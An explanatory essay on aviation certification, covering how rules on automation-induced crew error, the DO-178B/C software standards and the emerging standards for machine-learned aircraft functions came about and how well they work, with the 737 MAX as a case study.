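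At Nagoya in April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. He kept pushing the nose down to land while the autopilot adjusted the tailplane to raise it. The aircraft then pitched up steeply and stalled, and 264 people died. The Japanese investigators criticised the crew but also examined why pushing on the control column had not disconnected the autopilot. Airbus had already offered a modification that would have allowed this, but the airline had not yet installed it.

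### Testing what pilots understood

Accident reports cover only flights that ended in accidents, so they cannot show whether ordinary crews have the same trouble. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, American human factors researchers, began by collecting pilots' reports of being surprised by the automation and observing crews learning to fly the Boeing 737-300.

Sarter and Woods published an experiment in 1994 in which 20 airline pilots flew a scenario in a simulator that reproduced the 737-300's flight management system. The scenario included tasks and unexpected events that tested what each pilot knew about the automation. The pilots generally coped with routine tasks but had more difficulty in unusual situations where they had to predict a mode change or work out what the automation would do next. Many had gaps in their understanding that normal flying had never exposed.

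Sarter and Woods later surveyed 167 A320 pilots and tested 18 in full simulated flights. These pilots also described or showed automation surprises, although the A320 was a newer design with clearer displays. The mistakes were partly different. On older aircraft, a pilot typically selected something in the wrong mode, whereas on the A320 the automation more often did something the pilot had not directly asked for, and the pilot noticed late or did not intervene.

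The samples were small, and the researchers chose situations likely to cause trouble. Pilots who had experienced a surprise may also have been more willing to answer the survey. The studies are therefore poor evidence of how often confusion happens in service, but good evidence that qualified pilots can misunderstand automation that works as designed.

### The 1996 report

After Nagoya, the FAA set up a team with members from NASA and the European authorities, and advisers from universities including Woods's. The team studied highly automated aircraft from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. It reviewed research, accident reports and pilots' confidential reports, and met manufacturers, airlines and pilots' associations.

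In the FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), the team reported hearing concerns about mode awareness on every aircraft in the study, regardless of manufacturer. Pilots with thousands of hours on a type still asked what the automation was doing and what it would do next, so better training could not be the whole answer. The team acknowledged that highly automated aircraft had a better safety record than the previous generation, but feared that growing traffic would bring more accidents each year unless the accident rate fell.

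The team gave several reasons why certification had missed these problems. On human performance, the American design rules mainly covered workload. Evaluators had a method for judging whether pilots had too much to do, but no comparable one for judging whether a display would mislead them. Regulators mostly examined the flight deck as a whole during flight testing, when design changes were already expensive. Manufacturers sometimes wrote a new crew procedure instead of changing the design, and the hazard could return if an airline later revised or dropped that procedure.

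Precedent made changes even harder. Applicants often argued successfully that the FAA had approved a similar feature before, even when researchers had since learned more about its dangers. Without objective standards, officials also reached different conclusions about the same kind of design.

The team admitted that errors are much easier to identify after an accident. Its criticism of the A320 panel is convincing because someone had raised the problem beforehand. Evaluators had no agreed way to test whether the other displays would prevent the mistake. The team wanted the FAA to require an evaluation of design-induced errors for every type certificate. This was one of 51 recommendations, by Hansard's (1997) count.

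### Section 25.1302

In *Human factors for flight deck certification*, Harris traces the European rule on crew error directly to the 1996 report. A working group of regulators and manufacturers recommended the rule's text in June 2004. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted it in September 2007 as section 25.1302 of its design rules for large aeroplanes. The FAA followed in May 2013.

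The requirements, in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, apply to equipment that pilots use from their seats. The applicant must show that:

- pilots have the controls and information they need for their tasks;
- these are clear, usable in the time available, and let pilots see the effects of their actions where safety depends on it;
- the equipment behaves predictably and lets pilots intervene; and
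- as far as practicable, pilots can manage the errors that anyone could reasonably expect them to make.

The last requirement does not cover skill errors in manual flying. The rule assumes the pilots are qualified, trained on the equipment and acting in good faith.

If the A320's original window were up for certification today, the applicant would first identify the pilot's task, setting a descent, and then assess how novel, complex and integrated the feature is. EASA gives a knob with several modes as an example of a complex control, so the A320's would probably get extra scrutiny. The applicant and the agency would agree on a method, perhaps tests with pilots in a simulator, and on what the results would count towards. If pilots read "-33" as an angle and did not notice the resulting descent, the applicant would have trouble showing that the display was clear or that the error was manageable.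 The applicant could no longer rely so easily on training, because EASA's guidance warns against accepting a known design weakness on the grounds that pilots will be trained to handle it.

Applicants worried about the amount of judgement involved. In EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 3* (2007), the equipment maker Honeywell asked for practical examples of which methods would be enough for different designs. EASA answered that it could give more guidance only after people had used the rule. The aircraft maker Cessna later told the FAA that the criteria were highly subjective. The FAA replied that having no criteria caused more disagreement. That seems right, but written criteria did not end the disagreement. CATA (2018), a group of certification authorities, recorded different interpretations even though the European and American texts matched.

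### Counting the lag

Highly automated flight decks entered service in the early 1980s on the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, as FlightGlobal notes. Taking 1982 as the start gives these intervals:

| Starting point | Years to the European rule (2007) | Years to the FAA rule (2013) |
|---|---|---|
| First highly automated flight decks, about 1982 | 25 | 31 |
| A320 enters service, 1988 | 19 | 25 |
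| Mont Sainte-Odile, 1992 | 15 | 21 |
| FAA team's report, 1996 | 11 | 17 |

The lag before the first general rule on design-related crew error was therefore about 25 years. A narrower rule came slightly earlier, in April 2006, when the FAA revised its autopilot requirements to reduce confusion about modes, partly in response to the Mont Sainte-Odile crash.

Before either rule was adopted, European authorities had an interim policy on human factors, which they could apply through special conditions. Airbus cited this policy when it told EASA that a rule was not urgent. It wanted the agency to wait until the FAA was ready to adopt identical requirements, because human factors demonstrations were costly and different rules would put some manufacturers at a disadvantage. EASA went ahead, hoping to prompt the FAA to act.

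That took almost six more years, although nobody who commented on the American proposal opposed it. By then, manufacturers already met or intended to meet the European rule, according to the FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013). The FAA therefore calculated that its own version would make the two sets of requirements agree without adding costs or safety benefits.

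The rule also had limited reach. Garmin, an avionics company, told the FAA that most certification projects were changes to existing aircraft, which often did not have to meet the latest requirements. The FAA confirmed that an applicant could avoid newer rules if a change was not significant, if a part was unaffected, or if compliance would add little safety or be impractical. EASA had noticed a related problem when it proposed its rule. Its guidance on changed designs, written without considering crew error, gave a general avionics change as an example of one that was not significant.

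### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as the latest version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier versions, which made the nose rise more readily when the wing was already at a steep angle to the air. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the tailplane to push the nose down.

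MCAS read the wing's angle from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could stop it with switches on their control columns, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches. Boeing had removed the description of MCAS from the pilots' manual, so most pilots did not know it existed.

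A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people in total. Both aircraft had received false readings from a sensor. Unlike at Mont Sainte-Odile, a part had failed, but the crews had similar difficulty understanding what the automation was doing, while the false readings also set off warnings about stalling, airspeed and altitude.

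In line with FAA guidance, Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the tailplane and begin to correct it within about four seconds. On that assumption, Boeing judged that a false activation of MCAS in normal flight would not be catastrophic, so the rule against catastrophic single failures did not prevent MCAS from relying on one sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the tailplane's movement without the other warnings that a failed sensor would cause. A congressional investigation later reported that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had found the result catastrophic.

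The FAA had delegated much of the approval work, including work on the flight controls, to authorised Boeing employees. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tailplane 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. An international panel of aviation authorities found that information about these changes had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another. Few officials could therefore see the whole system.

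Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in 2012, and the FAA's human factors rule, section 25.1302, took effect in July 2013. The FAA generally applies the rules in force on the application date, so the MAX did not have to meet this one. The FAA also excused the MAX from parts of a rule on crew alerts, because Boeing argued that redesigning the existing system would be impractical.

### Did the rules fail, or the people applying them?

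Those who blame the way the rules were applied, rather than the rules themselves, can argue that Boeing withheld information from regulators. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA staff about MCAS. A year earlier, a committee appointed by the Transportation Department had concluded that the certification system was sound overall, and that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer. Existing rules could also have prevented Boeing from relying on a single sensor if the company had classified the sensor's failure correctly.

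The congressional investigators put more blame on the certification system, because two aircraft of a model the FAA had found compliant had crashed within five months. The international panel also criticised the certification process for concentrating on the parts Boeing had changed without adequately considering their combined effect on the aircraft and crew.

Boeing's own test result suggests that carefully applying the old rules would have exposed the danger. But the rules had a weakness regardless of what Boeing had disclosed. They made the hazard classification depend on an assumption about pilots without requiring a realistic test of it, and delegation left much of the relevant evidence with the company seeking approval.

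Section 25.1302 might have helped, because MCAS could behave unpredictably and was difficult to manage when it did. But the section covers equipment intended for pilots' use, and Boeing could have argued that software running in the background did not qualify. The section also assumes that crews are trained, which would have helped little unless somebody had decided that pilots needed training on MCAS.

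The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, normally activates only once for each high-angle event, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling on the column. Pilots also had to complete simulator training.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and it cannot delegate certain findings about critical features until it has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. The Act also directed the FAA to require applicants for significant design changes to consider effects on the whole aircraft and realistic pilot response times.

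In 2024, the FAA extended its requirements for safety management systems, which are organised procedures for finding and controlling hazards, to aircraft manufacturers. It also revised its general rules and guidance on system safety assessments that year. Section 25.1302 was still in the American rules in August 2026, according to the eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*.

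Congress was less strict about older designs. The 2020 Act barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Two further versions of the MAX had not been certified by then, so Congress exempted them. In return, it required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, both on the new versions and on MAX aircraft already in service.

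## From DO-178B to DO-178C: nineteen years between software standards

Aviation had software guidelines long before it had a rule on crew error. RTCA published the first edition, DO-178, in 1982 and revised it in 1985, in time for the A320, and again in 1992, as DO-178B. The next edition, DO-178C, did not appear until December 2011. In the nineteen years between, programmers adopted techniques that did not fit DO-178B.

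### Levels, objectives and tracing

Engineers first analyse the whole aircraft, under separate guidelines, to find out what could happen if each function failed. The worst effect sets the software's level, which determines how many of DO-178B's 66 objectives the developers must meet. The figures come from *DO-178C* by Brosgol and Comar (2010), who both work for AdaCore, a maker of programming tools that took part in the revision.

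| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prevents continued safe flight and landing | 66 | 25 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | 65 | 14 |
| C | Discomfort, possibly injuries | 57 | 2 |
| D | Some inconvenience | 28 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

An objective states what the developers must achieve, such as code that complies with the detailed requirements, and leaves the method to them. An independent check is one done by someone other than the developer. Level A has only one more objective than Level B, a stricter measure of testing, but it requires eleven more independent checks.

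Developers must also be able to trace every piece of code back to a requirement and forward to a test. Suppose that an aircraft should warn its crew if a door is unlocked while the aircraft is moving or an engine is running. In this made-up example, the work would go as follows:

1. The developers record the warning as a high-level requirement.
2. They break it down into low-level requirements, detailed enough to program from, such as which sensor signals to read.
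3. They write the code and link each part of it to a low-level requirement.
4. Testers write tests from the requirements, not from the code, and then measure how much of the code the tests have exercised.

When some code never runs during the tests, the developers have to find out why. If they forgot a requirement or a test, they add it. If the code is "dead", meaning it serves no requirement, they remove it. If it is an option that this aircraft does not use, they must show that it cannot run.

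### The strictest measure of testing

The door warning depends on three conditions: the door is unlocked (A), the aircraft is moving (B), and an engine is running (C). The program should give the warning if "A and (B or C)" is true. Level A software must meet a measure called modified condition/decision coverage, under which the tests have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough here:

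| Test | A: door unlocked | B: moving | C: engine running | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Yes |
| FTF | False | True | False | No |
| TFF | True | False | False | No |
| TFT | True | False | True | Yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, TTF and TFF only in B, and TFT and TFF only in C. Each pair has different outcomes. Testing every combination would take $2^3 = 8$ tests. A decision with $n$ conditions needs at least $n+1$ tests under this measure, so ten conditions might need 11 tests instead of 1,024.

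The lower levels require less. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement, and TTF alone would do that here. At Level B, each decision must also evaluate to both true and false, and TTF and FTF are enough for that. If the programmer had reversed the engine check, so that C counted as true when the engines were off, TTF and FTF would still give the right results, but TFF would produce a false warning and reveal the mistake.

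Even full coverage can miss errors. If the programmer had misplaced the brackets and written "(A and B) or C", all four tests would still give the right answers and satisfy the measure, but the crew would get a warning whenever an engine was running, even with every door locked. Replacing FTF with FFT would also satisfy the measure and would catch the error.

In *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst and Veerhusen report a survey in which many developers called the measure difficult and its cost exorbitant. They attribute some of the difficulty to the scarcity of published material on it.

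### Where newer techniques did not fit

In model-based development, engineers draw the software's intended behaviour as a diagram in a precise language, and a tool generates code from it. DO-178B relies on comparing requirements with code, but the diagram is partly a requirement and partly code. If an engineer draws the door warning with the brackets in the wrong place, and testers treat the diagram as the requirement, the code and the tests will contain the same mistake. DO-331, the supplement RTCA eventually published on models, therefore calls for engineers to derive the model from separate, higher-level requirements.

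Object-oriented programming causes trouble for tracing and coverage. Electronic Design gives the example of a program that calls a procedure named "Calibrate". Several types of object may each have their own version of the procedure, and the program selects one while it is running, according to the object it is handling. A tester who runs that line once has covered it, but has tried only one version. The others might give wrong results, take too long or use too much memory. According to Brosgol and Comar, the draft supplement offered developers three ways to deal with this:

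- prove mathematically that any type can safely stand in for another wherever the program allows it;
- run each type through all the tests for the types it can replace; or
- test every version that could run at every call.

With four versions and 25 calls, the last option would mean testing 100 combinations.

DO-178B mentioned formal methods as an alternative, but Rushby points out that much of its language on verification used the word "test". Developers who had proved a property of their program might therefore still have had to test it. The formal methods supplement, DO-333, lets proof replace some tests. Cofer (2012), in *DO-178C*, lists what developers must show to replace unit tests and the coverage measure. The analysis must cover each requirement completely, the set of requirements must be complete, and developers need a way to detect dead code and unexpected data flows. The method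 must also be sound, which means it never reports that a property holds when it might not. Tests on the actual hardware are still necessary.

A fourth document, DO-330, covers software tools. DO-178B set looser requirements for analysis tools than for compilers, because a faulty analysis tool can only miss an error, while a faulty compiler can introduce one. This made less sense once developers began to skip other work because of a tool's results. AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?* describes a tool that checks for procedures that call themselves, which could exhaust the memory. If the tool finds none, the developers might remove the program's checks for running out of memory. If the tool had missed one, the program could then run out of memory with no check to catch it, so DO-330 sets stricter requirements for tools used this way.

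### The committee, 2004 to 2011

According to Pothon's *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (2012), RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, approved a joint committee in December 2004. Rushby dates the start of the work to March 2005. The committee originally planned to finish in 2008. By early 2010 it expected to finish that December, but it finished in December 2011.

Under its terms of reference, the committee had to correct errors, fill gaps and make room for new techniques, while keeping the objectives independent of any particular technology. It also had to consider the cost to industry, and Pothon says the aim was to do all this "without raising the bar". One directive was originally to minimise changes to the existing text. After many procedural discussions, the members reworded it to allow whatever changes they needed to reflect current practice.

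Some members wanted a different kind of standard. In April 2005, Michael Holloway of NASA wrote to the committee's mailing list that minimising changes would keep the standard mostly prescriptive, which was becoming hard to justify on technical grounds. He preferred standards that require developers to argue that their system is safe. That August, Martyn Thomas of the software company Praxis went further, writing that the link between how developers work and how the resulting system behaves is too weak to justify confidence in its safety, and that certification should depend on a mathematically sound argument about the system itself.

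The committee chose what Brosgol and Comar call "minor surgery". It left most of the core text alone and put the new techniques into supplements, which add, remove or change objectives for developers who use those techniques. Brosgol and Comar's first reason is that DO-178B worked, since no software certified to Level A had caused a death in commercial aviation. Their second is that experience with safety cases was mixed, partly because safety cases tended to treat hazards one at a time, while most accidents combine several factors. The second reason is fair, but the first assumes that the standard produced the good record, which Thomas doubted.

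The committee's way of making decisions also favoured small changes. Anyone could join, and in 2009 it had about 110 regular participants, roughly half from the United States and half from Europe. Texts needed almost unanimous approval. Cofer, who worked for the equipment maker Rockwell Collins, describes the standard for consensus as "I can live with it". The members had proposed merging the guidelines for ground-based air traffic software into DO-178C, but the parent organisations rejected this, partly because some companies feared side effects on projects already under way.

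The committee intended to write down the reason for each objective early on, which would have answered Rushby's complaint that nobody had recorded these reasons. Pothon says the text came too late to help settle debates over the core document, though RTCA did publish it in a companion volume. Holloway (2015), in *Explicate '78*, was still working to uncover the argument implicit in the new edition more than three years after it appeared.

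Others complained about who had influence. Aviation Today's *DO-178C* quotes a participant who did not see the FAA "exercise a lot of control", and reports a perception that toolmakers had shaped the supplement on models in their own favour. The FAA replied that it knew of the concerns and intended to treat all applicants equally. The critics were anonymous and gave no example of a clause that favoured one company. But the people who understood the new tools best often worked for the companies that sold them, so they did have a conflict of interest.

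### Using the techniques before the standard was ready

Aviation Today reports that many companies were already using the new tools, but there was no agreement on how much credit the tools should earn towards certification. The FAA handled this through issue papers, each recording what the agency expected from one project and how the applicant would comply. Issue papers did for software roughly what special conditions do for a whole aircraft. European authorities had an equivalent, and software specialists from several authorities also published joint papers. ACG, the firm where Pothon works, complains in a presentation that these documents were piling up, were not always consistent, and did not come from any consensus.

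Caution and uncertainty slowed the adoption of some techniques. Rierson, of the FAA, wrote in *Object-Oriented Technology (OOT) in Civil Aviation Projects* that object-oriented programming was already widespread in other software but had seen limited use in civil aircraft. The FAA and NASA held workshops on it, which led to a handbook in October 2004.

Rockwell Collins went ahead with formal methods on the software that manages the windows of a cockpit display. Its engineers translated the written requirements into 563 precise properties. They then checked the design against these properties with a model checker, a program that examines every state a model can reach, and found 98 errors. One of the five subsystems had about $1.5 \times 10^{37}$ possible states, far more than anyone could test. The company still put the finished code through conventional testing.

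The FAA recognised DO-178C and its supplements on 19 July 2013 in *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013), more than twenty years after recognising DO-178B. EASA, the European authority, followed that September with *Amendment 10 to AMC-20* (2013). The FAA recommended the new edition but let companies that had used DO-178B continue with it, if necessary with more issue papers. Companies could also keep changing older software under the edition that applied when the FAA first approved it, unless a change introduced models, object-oriented programming or formal methods for the first time.

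Comar later told Aviation Today that the industry had only begun to get used to DO-178C and its supplements in recent years, as the engineers who review software for the FAA gained experience with them. RTCA's page *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* still listed DO-178C as the current edition in June 2026.

### Does the standard work?

When Rushby asked this in 2011, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, makes a similar observation about aircraft destroyed in passenger service. More than 22,000 certified jets were flying at the time, and he calls the result comforting and surprising.

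The record looks this good partly because of what people count as a software error. Daniels does not count the A320 accident at Warsaw against the record, treating it as a case of software that correctly implemented an unsafe requirement. MCAS also worked as Boeing had designed it in the two 737 MAX crashes, which happened after both papers. The distinction helps to locate the weakness, since Rushby finds that essentially all known failures of flight software came from wrong requirements and none from programming errors. DO-178B seems to be good at making code match its requirements, which is what its objectives are for.

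Even that success may have other causes. Rushby considers several:

- Investigators study every accident and incident, and the industry uses what they learn.
- Airliners resemble one another, so a single standard suits them all.
- A small number of experienced companies write most of the software, and many have a strong safety culture.
- Aircraft makers work closely with their suppliers.
- Reviewers check that developers really follow the guidelines.

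He worries that some of these protections are weakening, because companies have outsourced much of the work to firms without the same experience.

Rushby also offers an answer to his own question of how more evidence of correctness could mean fewer failures. He suggests treating the evidence as support for a claim that the software is perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Nobody can be certain of this, but an assessor can give it a probability. For a system that acts on demand,

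$$P(\text{fails}) \leq P(\text{imperfect}) \times P(\text{fails} \mid \text{imperfect}).$$

Nuclear regulators in effect assume that the software is imperfect and use tests to show that its chance of failure is below 1 in 1,000. If they accepted that careful development gives a 90% chance of perfection, the tests would only have to show a chance of failure below 1 in 100, which takes about a tenth as many tests.

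Aviation authorities do the reverse. They assume that imperfect software will fail, so the whole burden falls on the first factor. To reach one in a billion, Level A development would have to produce perfect software all but one time in a billion. Rushby doubts that it does. In 2005, a faulty sensor unit upset a Boeing 777 in flight near Perth, and an upset on an Airbus A330 in 2008 caused serious injuries. From incidents like these, he estimates that recent software fails about once in ten million hours, or more often. Makers also test the complete aircraft heavily, which might plausibly reduce the second factor to 1 in 1,000. The first would then be about

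$$\frac{10^{-7}}{10^{-3}} = 10^{-4}.$$

The estimate is rough, and Rushby admits to cutting corners, but it suggests that Level A contributes much less than the accident record implies.

Direct evidence is scarce because companies do not publish their data. Daniels cites an analysis of software for the C-130J military transport that found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between Levels A and B, but it covers only one aircraft and none of the lower levels. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, add that careful developers might comply with the standard and produce safe software without the standard being what made it safe. Some participants in a workshop they organised thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe systems without the standards.

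Daniels proposes an experiment in which one team would check an existing open-source program to Level D, and another would check it to Level C, then B, then A. Researchers could then compare the defects found with the effort spent. He fears that without such evidence, a company trying to save money might drop an activity that matters. That risk is a better argument for the committee's caution than the accident record, because it does not depend on knowing that DO-178B works.

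### In defence of slow consensus

Rushby thinks the slow process suits aircraft because new generations of aircraft arrive 10 or 20 years apart, so a committee that takes years to agree can still keep up. He also thinks open meetings bring in a wide range of knowledge. In *Thoughts from the DO-178C committee* (2011), Daniels asks whether large groups, which can consider every point of view, are better than small ones, which can write a more coherent document. He also asks whether a standard should record what everyone already accepts or set a goal for them to reach.

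The defence is convincing for the parts of DO-178B that deal with aircraft functions and their requirements. It is weaker for programming and testing, where, as Rushby acknowledges, methods change much faster than aircraft. Nobody has measured the harm caused by the delay, but the 98 errors in the cockpit display suggest that developers missed faults when they put off formal methods until they could get certification credit for them.

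The supplements should make the next revision easier, since a committee can add another without reopening the core text. None of the three from 2011 was written for functions that a computer learns from examples, which may have no detailed requirements to trace the code to.

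## Machine learning in aircraft: writing a standard for learned functions

Rules that pick out a runway in a camera image from every angle and in every light are hard to write, so engineers train a neural network on example images. The FAA's *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021) covers one such detector, which the Swiss company Daedalean developed for small aircraft as a back-up to satellite navigation. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* reports that, in flight tests, the detector found runways that had appeared in its training images and others that had not. An authority would still need some reason to expect the detector to work at airports where it has not been tested, and the checks in DO-178C provide hardly any.

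### Why checking the code is not enough

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results. In a common design, it passes on the total if that is positive and zero otherwise:

$$y = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

The first inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the final outputs might be the positions of the runway's four corners. In supervised learning, people mark the corners on thousands of images but don't choose the individual weights. A training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to the marked positions.

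The code that runs the finished network is little more than a few loops around this formula. The same code could detect cats if it were given different weights, so reviewing it shows almost nothing about how well the network finds runways.

Coverage measures fail for a similar reason. One photograph passes through every layer, so a single test can execute every line. Even the strictest measure adds little, because the code only decides whether a total is positive and whether a loop has finished. Each decision has one condition, and one photograph will normally produce both outcomes of each decision. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer confirm in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can give 100% coverage.

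If none of the training images showed snow, the detector might miss every snow-covered runway, yet a test on one summer photograph would still give full coverage. In ordinary software, developers can discover a missing test or requirement by finding code that never runs during the tests. A network has no separate code for snow, so they can't discover the gap this way. Cofer (2023), an engineer at Collins Aerospace, also considers the rules on tracing irrelevant to networks. An auditor can trace "warn the crew if a door is unlocked" to particular lines of code, but no particular weights correspond to "find the runway in rain". The closest substitute is to trace that requirement to the rainy images in the training data.

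The difficulty is that nobody knows how the detector will respond to images that nobody has tried. It does not behave randomly, though. Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace, quoted in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), points out that a network whose weights no longer change always gives the same output for the same input. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, a web page about the organisation's AI working group, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, which is misleading for such a network.

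### The committee, 2019 to 2026

SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI in 2019, known as G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE. It was supposed to explain within six months where existing standards fell short. SAE published the result, *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, in April 2021, though EUROCAE dates its edition to the end of 2020. A taxonomy of terms followed in December 2024.

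The standard has two numbers, ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened the draft to public comment that August. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June.

It missed that date. In June, EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. In October, the working group's page listed it as an unpublished draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and gave a target of June 2027 for a companion report on use cases. If the committee meets the December target, it will have taken about seven years, as long as the DO-178C committee took.

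### The proposed method, applied to a runway detector

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests. The draft adds another V for the learning, which makes a W. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the stages, and the details of the runway detector here are made up:

1. The engineers define the operational design domain. The detector might have to find paved runways by day from up to three miles away. They also assess what could happen if it failed, which sets the software level.
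2. They write requirements for the detector and its data. The images must cover the whole domain, including wet surfaces and low sun, and the marked corners must be accurate. The engineers divide the images into sets for training, for comparing versions during development, and for the final test.
3. They train the network and record the data, settings and tools, so that an auditor can trace how they produced the final version. Then they freeze the weights.
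4. They check generalisation, which is how well the network performs on images it has not seen. They also check that slight blur or noise does not upset it.
5. They transfer the network to the aircraft's computer, which is much less powerful than the machines used for training, and show that its performance has not suffered. The code and hardware then go through the usual standards.
6. Once the detector is in service, the maker looks for worsening performance and for conditions that have drifted away from the training data.

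In its guidance, EASA calls the work on data and training "learning assurance", a counterpart to the development assurance that authorities already accept for software.

EASA also asks for a numerical bound on how badly the network might do on new data. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, gives an idea of what this involves. If the detector gets a fraction $\hat{e}$ of $n$ independent test images wrong, then with 95% confidence its true error rate $e$ satisfies

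$$e \leq \hat{e} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 images and a measured error rate of 1%, the true rate is below about 2.2%.

This holds only if the images are independent and resemble those the detector will meet in service. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 1,800 images in a one-minute approach, but they are so alike that they may provide little more evidence than a single image. An overall average can also hide a high error rate in particular conditions. If only 100 of the 10,000 images show wet runways at dusk, a perfect score on those still allows an error rate of up to 3% in such conditions, by the $3/n$ rule. The inequality doesn't show that the data represent the real world, so the engineers have to argue that separately. At the panel Evans covered, an engineer from the air taxi company Joby Aviation said this was hard but manageable.

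### What the draft leaves out

The standard's first issue covers only supervised learning completed before installation. It applies up to Level C, where a failure might cause discomfort and possibly injuries, and the committee has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B. A detector that only advises the pilot might fit within these limits, but one that lands the aircraft probably would not. Daedalean once planned to certify its landing guidance at Level C when it assisted the pilot, and at Level B when it controlled the aircraft in an emergency landing.

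Systems that go on learning in service are excluded because the evidence applies to one fixed set of weights. If the detector adjusted itself after every landing, its test results would soon be out of date. Makers can instead retrain a network on the ground and load the new version, as Daedalean's chief executive suggested to Scerri. But retraining can change every weight, and the research group AVSI reports that it was already asking, in an industry project it ran in 2020, how much retraining a new sensor would require.

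The committee has also postponed covering reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. It is preparing separate reports on information security and human factors. Leaving human factors until later is risky, because a pilot may trust a neat outline on a screen even when it marks the wrong strip of tarmac, and aviation has already been slow to write rules about crew error.

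The FAA has a more basic objection, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. It thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error, the effect of small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. This is a good point, since a careful team can still train a poor detector. But the measurements depend on the quality of the test images, and a reviewer needs evidence about the process to know where those images came from.

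### Rules first in Europe, projects first in the United States

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they do without a person. These AI levels are separate from the software levels, which depend on the consequences of failure. The descriptions in the middle column follow EASA (2026).

| AI level | Role of the system | What a runway detector might do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information with no link to decisions | Sort recorded images of landings |
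| 1 | Assists a person | Outline the runway on the pilot's display |
| 2 | Acts under human oversight | Steer towards the runway while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention | Land if the pilot is unconscious |

EASA published a concept paper on Level 1 in December 2021 and extended it to Level 2 in March 2024. It presents the 2024 paper as guidance for applicants until formal rules exist, and applies it to individual projects through special conditions. At first, EASA will accept only supervised learning and will not accept learned components at software Levels A or B.

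On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed general rules in NPA 2025-07, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. The rules cover assurance, human factors and ethics for AI Levels 1 and 2. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they also cover unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for patterns in unlabelled data.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objected to "black box" systems whose decisions nobody can understand or track, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Taken literally, that objection might rule out any runway detector based on a large network. In its guidance, EASA asks for a level of explanation suited to the user, and for extra safety measures where nobody can fully explain the network. One form of explanation is a heatmap, which can highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the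 network's answer. A heatmap would help an engineer discover that the detector was relying on a nearby road, but one that shows it relying on the runway in one image is weak evidence that it will do so in the next.

Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. EASA had not published its responses in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In June, the agency issued another draft concept paper. It added reinforcement learning, AI Level 3, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules or knowledge. A second proposal is supposed to adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA is worried that ED-324 will arrive too late to support its rules.

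The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out a general approach without detailed rules. The agency intends to keep its existing methods wherever they work, start with functions whose failure would do little harm, and use issue papers to settle new questions project by project. It distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights are fixed, from "learning" systems, which change in use, and will at first approve only learned systems. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the designers.

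### What authorities have approved

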